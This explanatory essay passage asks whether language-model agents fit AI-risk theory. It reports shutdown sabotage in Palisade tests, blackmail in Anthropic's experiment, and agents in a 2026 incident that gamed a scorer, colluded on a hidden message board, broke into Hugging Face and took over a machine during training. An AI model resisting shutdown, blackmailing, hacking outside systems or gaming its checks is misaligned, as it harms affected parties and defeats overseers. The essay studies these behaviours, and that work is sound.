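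Nayebi proves that the design is exactly corrigible in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the machine have different information. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. If the machine has learned each of the five functions with only a small average error and plans nearly optimally, the probability of violating any of the safety requirements stays below a bound.

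Designers would still have to train a system to recognise deference, truthfulness and low impact accurately, even in situations the training data may not cover. Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure) now lies in this step. A small average error may also hide large errors in rare cases, and a capable planner is good at finding those cases. The theorem's bound accounts for these errors only if the measured average also holds in the situations the planner seeks out.

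*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. In this case, the human's message includes an instruction about shutdown. The "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title are scales on which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one, much like Nayebi's order of priority. The machine learns people's preferences from what they tell it, so a wrong model of how their messages relate to their preferences could mislead it here too.

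## Do today's AI agents behave like the agents in the theory?

Nayebi's machine has five utility functions, and most other machines in the theory have one. Developers don't write a utility function into a *language-model agent*, which is a language model running in a loop with tools, memory and a task. The theory describes such an agent well only if it behaves roughly as if it had a utility function. According to an old argument, any sufficiently capable agent will behave that way. Researchers have also begun to check whether language-model agents do, by measuring models' preferences and errors and by studying what agents do when something blocks their task.

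### The money pump

The argument is about *coherence*, which means having preferences that a single utility function can describe. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can charge it $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent is back where it started but has lost $3, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. No utility function describes this agent, because the function would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

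Philosophers have devised similar traps, called *money pumps*, for agents that break other rules of expected utility theory. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, at least to observers less capable than itself. The process that makes the agent capable should also remove most habits that waste its resources, and people won't be able to find the few that remain.

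Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this predicts almost nothing. If a utility function can depend on everything that happens, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at each moment, and 0 to all the others. This robot has no interest in money or survival beyond what twitching requires. Even the trader's victim is coherent if it values making those three swaps.

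To predict that an agent will gather resources, we must also assume that it cares about outcomes in the world, such as how much money it has, and not about its own movements. Shah doesn't deny that future systems may be like this. People may well build them that way because goal-directed systems are useful. But that is a prediction about what people will build, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of coherence.

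Thornley goes further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The theorems people usually cite, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, prove that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. They don't prove that an agent violating an axiom will lose anything. Only money-pump arguments could show that, and these need further assumptions.

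Completeness is the axiom he most wants to reject. The person who can't choose between teaching and carpentry, even when carpentry pays $100 more, violates it. If she starts with an offer of carpentry at the higher salary, she might swap it for teaching, then swap teaching for carpentry at the lower salary, because she has no preference between the options in either swap. She would end up $100 worse off than she started. She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, and she can follow that rule without filling the gap in her preferences. So an agent can be very capable, and immune to this trap, without being an expected utility maximiser. Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on agents of this kind being possible.

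A weaker, empirical claim survives these replies. Developers train agents to finish tasks in the world without wasting effort, and this training may well make the agents' choices more consistent. Researchers can measure how consistent it has made them.

### How consistent are models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, each described in a short text such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked it to answer only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because the order can affect the answer, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

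They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick the better one 84% of the time. If the averages differ by 2, it should do so 98% of the time. The more accurately these scores predict choices the team didn't use to calculate them, the more coherent the preferences are.

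Larger models fitted the theory better and had fewer of the cycles that the trader exploits. If a model chose at random, three outcomes would form a cycle in two of the eight possible patterns of choices, or 25% of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. That is a big improvement, but a trader needs only one cycle, and 500 outcomes can form more than 20 million groups of three. Even a rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 cycles.

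Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The larger a model was, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Larger models also tended to value situations according to where they were likely to lead, which is a first step towards valuing things as means to an end. This effect disappeared when the team made the probabilities in these scenarios unrealistic. When the models could answer freely, for instance by naming a painting to save from a fire, the largest ones picked their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

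The findings on power are mixed. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI system power without coercion, but larger models didn't favour them more. Larger models tended to strongly oppose gaining power by coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less in favour of outcomes in which their own preferences would later reverse. This resembles the drive to keep one's final goals, which is on Bostrom's list, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

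The experiment makes models answer "A" or "B", so a model can't report that it has no preference. If its answers split evenly, it might be indifferent or have one of Thornley's preferential gaps. The study also mostly measures the preferences models give in one-letter answers, while an agent that works for hours has many more chances to lose track of what it is doing.

### How consistent are their mistakes?

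Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time, as a system with a wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. They split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a bias of −10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time has no bias, because its answers average 100, but it has a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

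They measured it with at least 30 attempts per question on science and general-knowledge tests, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Those questions also tend to be harder, which could explain the result. So for each question, the team compared the attempts in which a model reasoned for longer than usual with the shorter ones. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent.

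The effect of model size depended on the task. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

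Variance is easier to remove than bias, at least in a test. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 20 and a variance of 100, so that 83% of its error is incoherent. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 10 but doesn't change the bias, so incoherence falls to 33%. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they combined answers from o4-mini. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

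They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks all had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals closely matched the intended ones. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to become the main source of error as models improve. This exception is important because the usual argument for misaligned goals starts from a flawed reward.

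### Do the two studies conflict?

"Coherent" means different things in the two papers. Mazeika and colleagues would call the trader's victim incoherent because its preferences go in a circle. Hägele and colleagues could call the same agent perfectly coherent because it makes the same mistake every time. Conversely, a model could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still get a long calculation wrong in a different way on each attempt.

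A model may show fairly stable preferences when asked about them but act on them unreliably over a long task, so both sets of results can be true of the same model. The researchers disagree about which result to extrapolate. Mazeika and colleagues see value systems that are starting to guide behaviour, whereas Hägele and colleagues doubt that language models will act as consistent optimisers without considerable effort by developers. Long tasks with flawed rewards matter most for loss of control, and neither study tested them directly.

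### Shutdown and blackmail

Researchers have also tested models in situations where the theory predicts trouble. If an agent does something in such a test that its developers didn't want, the behavior has several possible explanations.

- A convergent drive. The agent protects itself or gains resources for the reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom gave. If this is right, the behaviour should appear across many different tasks.
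- Over-eager task completion. The agent removes an obstacle to the task in front of it and has no interest in survival or resources beyond that.
- Imitation. The situation resembles a story, and the model continues it the way such stories usually go. Details of the plot should then make a big difference.
- A faulty setup. The instructions conflict, or the task is impossible. The behaviour should stop once someone fixes the problem.

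Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test in 2025. A model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 even when it had.

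Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They pointed out that the model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. This is evidence that the original behaviour came from a faulty setup rather than a wish to survive.

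Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. How often they did so depended heavily on the prompt's wording, including whether it made survival seem to be at stake. Conflicting instructions therefore explain much of the original result but probably not every case.

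Over-eager task completion fits most of the remaining evidence, since the models were usually trying to finish the maths problems. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, because the robot that fetches the coffee also resists shutdown only so that it can finish its task. The Palisade tests don't show an agent protecting itself for the sake of anything beyond its current task, or planning in advance to do so. An agent that resists only to finish its current task is much easier to correct, because people can wait until it has finished or tell it more clearly that stopping comes first.

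Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models from several developers as email assistants at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the assistant learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In some runs, the company's new direction also conflicted with the assistant's assigned goal. Either this conflict or the threat of replacement was enough on its own to lead some models to blackmail. When neither was present, the models almost never did so.

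That comparison supports the idea that the models were protecting a goal or their own position. But the researchers had deliberately closed off most other options, and a story with an affair and a threatened employee makes blackmail an obvious next step in the plot. Having trained on thousands of thrillers, the models may simply have been continuing a familiar story.

Anthropic's test can't settle whether imitation explains the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. That difference might count against imitation, but the researchers didn't control what the model wrote, and a model imitating a character in a thriller could also write that its situation was real. The test does show that general training in good behaviour didn't prevent blackmail in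 this situation, and an email from an agent imitating a blackmailer would still reach a real person. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in actual use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed this as a test of loss of control, so it avoids the complaint that researchers contrived the scenario. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. It also let three outsiders examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,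 2026).

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant them to work alone, without internet access. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and later gained internet access. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

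The outside investigators studied what the agents were trying to achieve by using AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. An agent could be placed in more than one category if it gave several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
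| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For roughly 60 of the 100, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, and for about 30 it seemed to be finding solutions. Many of the agents had already worked out the flag by cheating. They had read a paper about the test and thought the scorer would also check *how* they had found the flag, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

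A faulty setup clearly contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, which cut their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate.

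But the setup can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they knew they were doing something nobody had asked for. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and in their reasoning they often described the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope. One agent acknowledged this and then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Unlike the models in Palisade's first test, these agents weren't confused about which instruction took priority.

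Over-eager task completion, or more exactly eagerness to satisfy the scorer, is the best single explanation. It also fits what OpenAI found when it reviewed the research model's training. The model had cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on, and some of this behavior had earned reward. In one case, a training task required an agent to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the whole machine and changed the time. Training then reinforced what had worked, which is the mechanism Turner describes.

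The idea that the agents were imitating a familiar plot is less convincing here than in the blackmail test, because they spent days on technical work that responded to the results they were getting. It is more plausible that they imitated each other. During the main period of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined, most of them soon after finding it, and OpenAI says that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them.

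### Was there a convergent drive?

Two thirds of the agents in the sample were interested in infrastructure or credentials in general, which is the strongest evidence in the incident for a convergent drive. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and began to pursue access, information and other capabilities that might be useful to the "collective". They often collected a credential without a clear idea of how it would help, because it might be useful to somebody later, much as the theory predicts for agents with different goals. But most of these agents had similar goals, since they all wanted to get past the same scorer, so the incident doesn't test whether agents with very different goals would converge.

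Their attitude to survival fits the theory less well. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their run or make them fail their task, because the results would help other agents. One had a very large budget left but thought it had already spoiled its chance of a passing score. It reasoned that its utility might be close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that values staying in operation only as a means would reason this way once survival no longer served its goal, but the theory's standard agent would have no reason to help the others. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. The habit of helping may have a similar source, though the outside investigators didn't study how it arose.

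One agent's reasoning was close to a textbook calculation of expected utility. It dropped a planned experiment on the scorer after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk of failing its task. Other agents were far from the theory's ideal. One announced a risky step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

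This mixture fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for flawed rewards. The agents' methods were often chaotic, but hundreds of them kept returning to the same unintended aim over several days. Nobody has applied the error measure to the transcripts, so the comparison is informal. Still, it is a reason not to take much comfort from incoherence. A group can make many random mistakes and still reach its goal, because its members try many things and share whatever works.

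Several observations also count against the most pessimistic reading. When the agents tried to deceive, they mainly targeted the automated scorer and security checks that were in their way, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. In rare cases, ethical concerns stopped an agent. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But no agent in the transcripts tried to warn a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in the whole collection in which an agent considered doing so.

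The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators say it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could have misled them without their noticing. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of them, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. The evidence supports the claim that it was a major warning shot better than the claim that it might be the last, which is a forecast about how later systems will behave.

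### Other incidents in 2026

Later reports describe similar events in less detail. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into files on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. As far as anyone has found, it reached no patient records. In November, Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) listed this case alongside others in which agents in training or evaluation had reached a research organisation's private data and altered another party's database. These cases confirm that the break-in at Hugging Face wasn't the only time an agent entered someone else's systems. Without the agents' reasoning, we can't tell whether they were acting on a convergent drive or trying to finish a task by any available route.

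TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a more ordinary case, relying on the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, and the project's instructions sent it to a file containing an access token as well as production passwords. Over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. Once, when it couldn't find the file, it collected all the computer's settings instead, which exposed more passwords. It then reported the leak and recommended replacing the passwords.

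The assistant was over-eager to complete its task, and its workplace was badly arranged. It gathered far more access than it needed, but it used that access only for the task and reported what it had done without being asked. Counting every leaked password as evidence of power-seeking would be badly misleading.

The public record often lacks the details needed to make such distinctions. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger in which the company Manifold Security lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 where agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 of them (24%) and the exact model and version in about 7 (12%). The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. The ledger can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because it leaves out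 unreported incidents and the many tasks that went well.

### The case that these systems aren't agents in the relevant sense

Sceptics can accept all these reports and still deny that the theory applies. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not "normal" agents. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognisable as the same thing later, and reasonably consistent in its behaviour. It is doubtful whether language models meet any of these conditions.

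A language model keeps no memory between calls, so any continuity an agent has comes from text that other software feeds back into it. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change of wording can alter what looks like a goal. Everything the model "knows" about its situation also reaches it as text, which may be incomplete or written to mislead it. Adding notes and past conversations makes the system look more like a persistent agent, but Perrier and Bennett reply that the persistence belongs to whoever keeps the notes. If so, it may not make sense to ask what such a system's ultimate goal is.

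Much of the evidence supports them. The shutdown results changed with the wording of the prompt, and OpenAI reports that different instructions and software reduced attacks by a factor of more than 100. An agent with a fixed final goal, as Bostrom imagines it, shouldn't behave so differently when someone rewrites its instructions. Developers can apparently prevent a lot of bad behaviour with simple changes like these, as long as nobody else controls the text that reaches the agent.

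This may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can apparently do some of what worries the theorists without having a stable identity. The Hugging Face agent that started the message board was running out of budget when a fresh copy with the same task appeared. It passed on its notes, and the new copy took over the project and assigned work to hundreds of others. Perrier and Bennett could fairly ask whether the agent was the first copy, the second, or the whole board, and the answer matters for deciding what to monitor and whom to hold responsible. But the pursuit of the goal continued after the run that began it had ended, without any lasting memory inside the model.

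Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that a language model's mistakes build up because it produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an agent would complete 100 steps correctly 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. On this view, language models will never be the formidable planners the theory describes.

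The formula is right, but its assumptions don't hold for agents that can notice a mistake and try again. In July, agents worked for days, tested each other's results and recovered from many failures. They were still unreliable, and much of their effort came to nothing, so LeCun may still be right that reaching human-level intelligence requires a different design. He favours a system that would plan by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing those that best satisfy its objectives, including built-in safety objectives. Such a system would be much closer to the agents in the theory than a language model is. If he is right about what comes next, the theory may be a poor description of today's systems but a good one of their successors, and it would matter a lot whether his safety objectives have the same problems as earlier proposals.

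Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, make the broadest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a powerful tool that, like electricity, spreads through society over decades. What an AI system can do in the world depends on the access people give it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to extend that access gradually. They argue that an agent that pursued its goals with no regard for what people meant would cause visible problems in a minor job long before anyone gave it an important one. People can also limit the damage with ordinary engineering, such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, without first solving the problem of the agent's goals.

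They see the July incident as a security failure at one company. Their opponents have to concede much of this, because the safeguards were weaker than usual and OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It isn't obvious that a theory of ideal agents would have helped as much as better monitoring.

The incident poses a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. Their argument relies on people testing a system before they trust it with anything important, but these agents did their damage during a test, and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the significance wasn't clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. If capable agents can obtain access that people haven't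 granted, control depends on how well the barriers hold and how quickly someone notices when they fail, even if the agents are only trying to pass a test.

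## Who reached these worries, and who had read whom?

The worry that people might lose control of their machines is much older than AI agents that can break into another company's computers. Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have all arrived at some version of it. Many of them had read or met each other, so how much their agreement proves depends partly on who influenced whom. Their conclusions were also often weaker than later summaries suggest.

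### Butler's readers

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted, in "Darwin among the Machines", that machines would keep improving until they replaced people as the rulers of the planet. He recommended destroying all of them, and later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon*. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2012 while he was running MIRI, starts with Butler's essay.

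Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, knew the novel. In 1951, he argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines would soon overtake people, because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as the machines do in *Erewhon*. He didn't claim that they would have the wrong goals or kill anyone. In a radio talk that year, he described the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

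It's hard to tell how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of his papers, dismissed the ending as "comic-strip stuff", while other scholars see a serious point behind the joke. Muehlhauser's timeline and *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander's 2015 list of worried experts, both quote Turing's prediction but stop just before he mentions Butler. Someone who sees only the quotation could easily think Turing came up with the idea himself.

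Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He discussed it with Turing in England in 1947. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) also cites Butler's prediction, so the two best-known early warnings from scientists share a literary source, though their arguments are quite different.

### Machines that take instructions literally

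Wiener began with programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat their programmers, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. He took this as proof that a machine can do more than its designers put into it.

Such a machine can be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it isn't more intelligent, because people control things by watching what happens and correcting it. Wiener compares this to a disease in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient can't stand up. Someone with a hand on the off switch has a similar problem if the machine works too fast for them to know when to turn it off.

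In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. The owner is bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to direct a nuclear war. It has to practise on war games because people would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

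Wiener concludes that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". This is close to the modern worry about flawed proxies. He doesn't argue that the machine would protect itself or seek power, and he expects the brain to stay ahead of machines in some respects for a long time. He comes nearest to the problem of corrigibility when he compares machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he writes, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together.

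Later writers often cite this article, but it may have had little influence on the people who founded MIRI. A post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the agent foundations discussion takes place, is titled *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. Its writer was struck by how strongly the article overlapped with the forum's themes, which suggests that at least one regular reader had learned those themes from somebody else.

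### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good broke German codes with Turing during the Second World War, and the two played chess and talked about intelligent machines. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good was also inspired by artificial neural networks, which IBM asked him to evaluate in 1960. But Good had already written in 1959, in a text quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, that a good enough machine could design an even better one, setting off an "explosion". He wrote that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

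Good's best-known version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that this would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

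People often leave out that condition. Peter Norvig, who wrote an AI textbook with Russell, omits it in an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), and Alexander's list does too. Barrat points out that people also usually omit the opening sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine *soon*. Good was recommending that we build the machine. He saw losing control of it as something to watch for, and remarked that hardly anyone raised this outside science fiction.

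By 1970 Good was more worried. Some people had suggested staying ready to switch off the machine's power, as Turing had in 1951. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good's definition and mentions John von Neumann. Vinge argued that people couldn't keep a superintelligent machine locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could think for a year while they thought for about 32 seconds, and sooner or later you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge predicted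 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within 30 years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He considered human extinction possible but didn't claim it was certain.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, supposedly gave an early example of instrumental convergence. In his example, a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more computers. The usual source is Russell and Norvig's textbook, which reports only that Minsky "once suggested" it, so the remark is hard to date. It's also unclear whether he meant it as a prediction or a joke. He knew Vinge's work, since he wrote an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names* in 1984.

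### Rational choice

In the 1990s and 2000s, these ideas spread to a small community whose members talked to each other constantly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself about AI and never went to university, read Vinge as a teenager. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's argument and cites Vinge. Yudkowsky's later paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion opens with Good's paragraph.

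Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the extropians mailing list, a discussion group started in 1991 for people enthusiastic about technology that would transform humanity. According to Muehlhauser, list members proposed many of the ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later published. He also says subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so we can't tell who first thought of some of the ideas.

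Omohundro came from outside this group. He had trained in physics and been a professor of computer science. His 2008 argument used the economists' theory of rational choice to work out what a rational agent would do with almost any goal, which was a different starting point from Good's and Vinge's. But he knew of the earlier work, since Alexander's list quotes him referring to Yudkowsky's call for "friendly AI". The basic idea had also appeared in fiction. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program seeks resources, protects itself and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

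Omohundro concluded, fairly hopefully, that people needed to understand these drives so that they could design utility functions that led to good results. Bostrom drew on Omohundro's work in 2012, but claimed only that his own two theses pointed to "some potential dangers" in building a superintelligent agent. In his 2014 book, he went further and asked whether disaster was the default outcome. A reader who knows only the book might think that he had already concluded in the 2012 paper that it was.

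### Reinforcement learning and the standard model

Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealised agent AIXI, and his student Shane Legg studied reinforcement learning in its most general form. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. From this definition, Legg concluded in his 2008 dissertation that a machine with enough of this ability would come close to having absolute power, so people should prepare carefully to avert a disaster and perhaps bring about great prosperity.

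This looks like an independent route, since it starts from a definition that leaves out motives. But Legg has said that Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that such machines were coming. The two groups later mixed, and Leike wrote a paper with MIRI researchers. Hutter also reached a different conclusion from Legg's. In 2012, he imagined a society of intelligent agents competing for computing power in a simulated world, where the value of an individual life might suddenly drop.

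Legg and his DeepMind co-founders made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. In 2015, though, they wrote in the Edge.org collection that the reality was "not so extreme" as the doomsday images in the media. These positions are compatible, because a person can take a distant danger seriously and still dislike how the media present it. But citing only one of them can make Legg sound much more or less worried.

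Stuart Russell came to the problem from the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine an objective to optimise. The first edition of his textbook, published in 1995, long before Omohundro's paper, ended with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. His later answer draws partly on other people, including Wiener, whose warning about the purpose we put into a machine he cites. Alexander's list shows that he also credits Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that a capable machine with the wrong values could cause problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems".

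Russell's worry applies only if machines are more capable than people and have the wrong values. He compares AI safety to the work of nuclear fusion researchers, who treat containing the reaction as part of their job. In 2015, MIRI listed both Russell and Omohundro among its advisors. That doesn't mean they got their opinions from MIRI, but we can't say the three reached their views independently without checking what each had worked out before they met.

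### Changes of mind

Some of the people most worried about AI used to think it wasn't dangerous, or at least that the danger wasn't urgent. Their reasons for changing their minds show which premise they revised.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. MIRI says he gave up this assumption when he first looked into the alignment problem. In essays from 2008, he recalls that he began working out how to give a machine a morality before he thought this would be necessary. The technical difficulties then convinced him that it was. So he changed his mind about something close to the orthogonality thesis, but not much about how powerful future machines would be.

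Good moved in the same direction over a longer period. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a biographical note from 1998, Good recalled writing that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent a machine takeover. He still believed the explosion would happen but no longer trusted people to manage it.

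Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

- Digital systems may learn better than brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had at most one trillion. Yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person.
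- Copies of a digital model can learn different things and share all of it at once. People have to explain what they know to each other, which is much slower.

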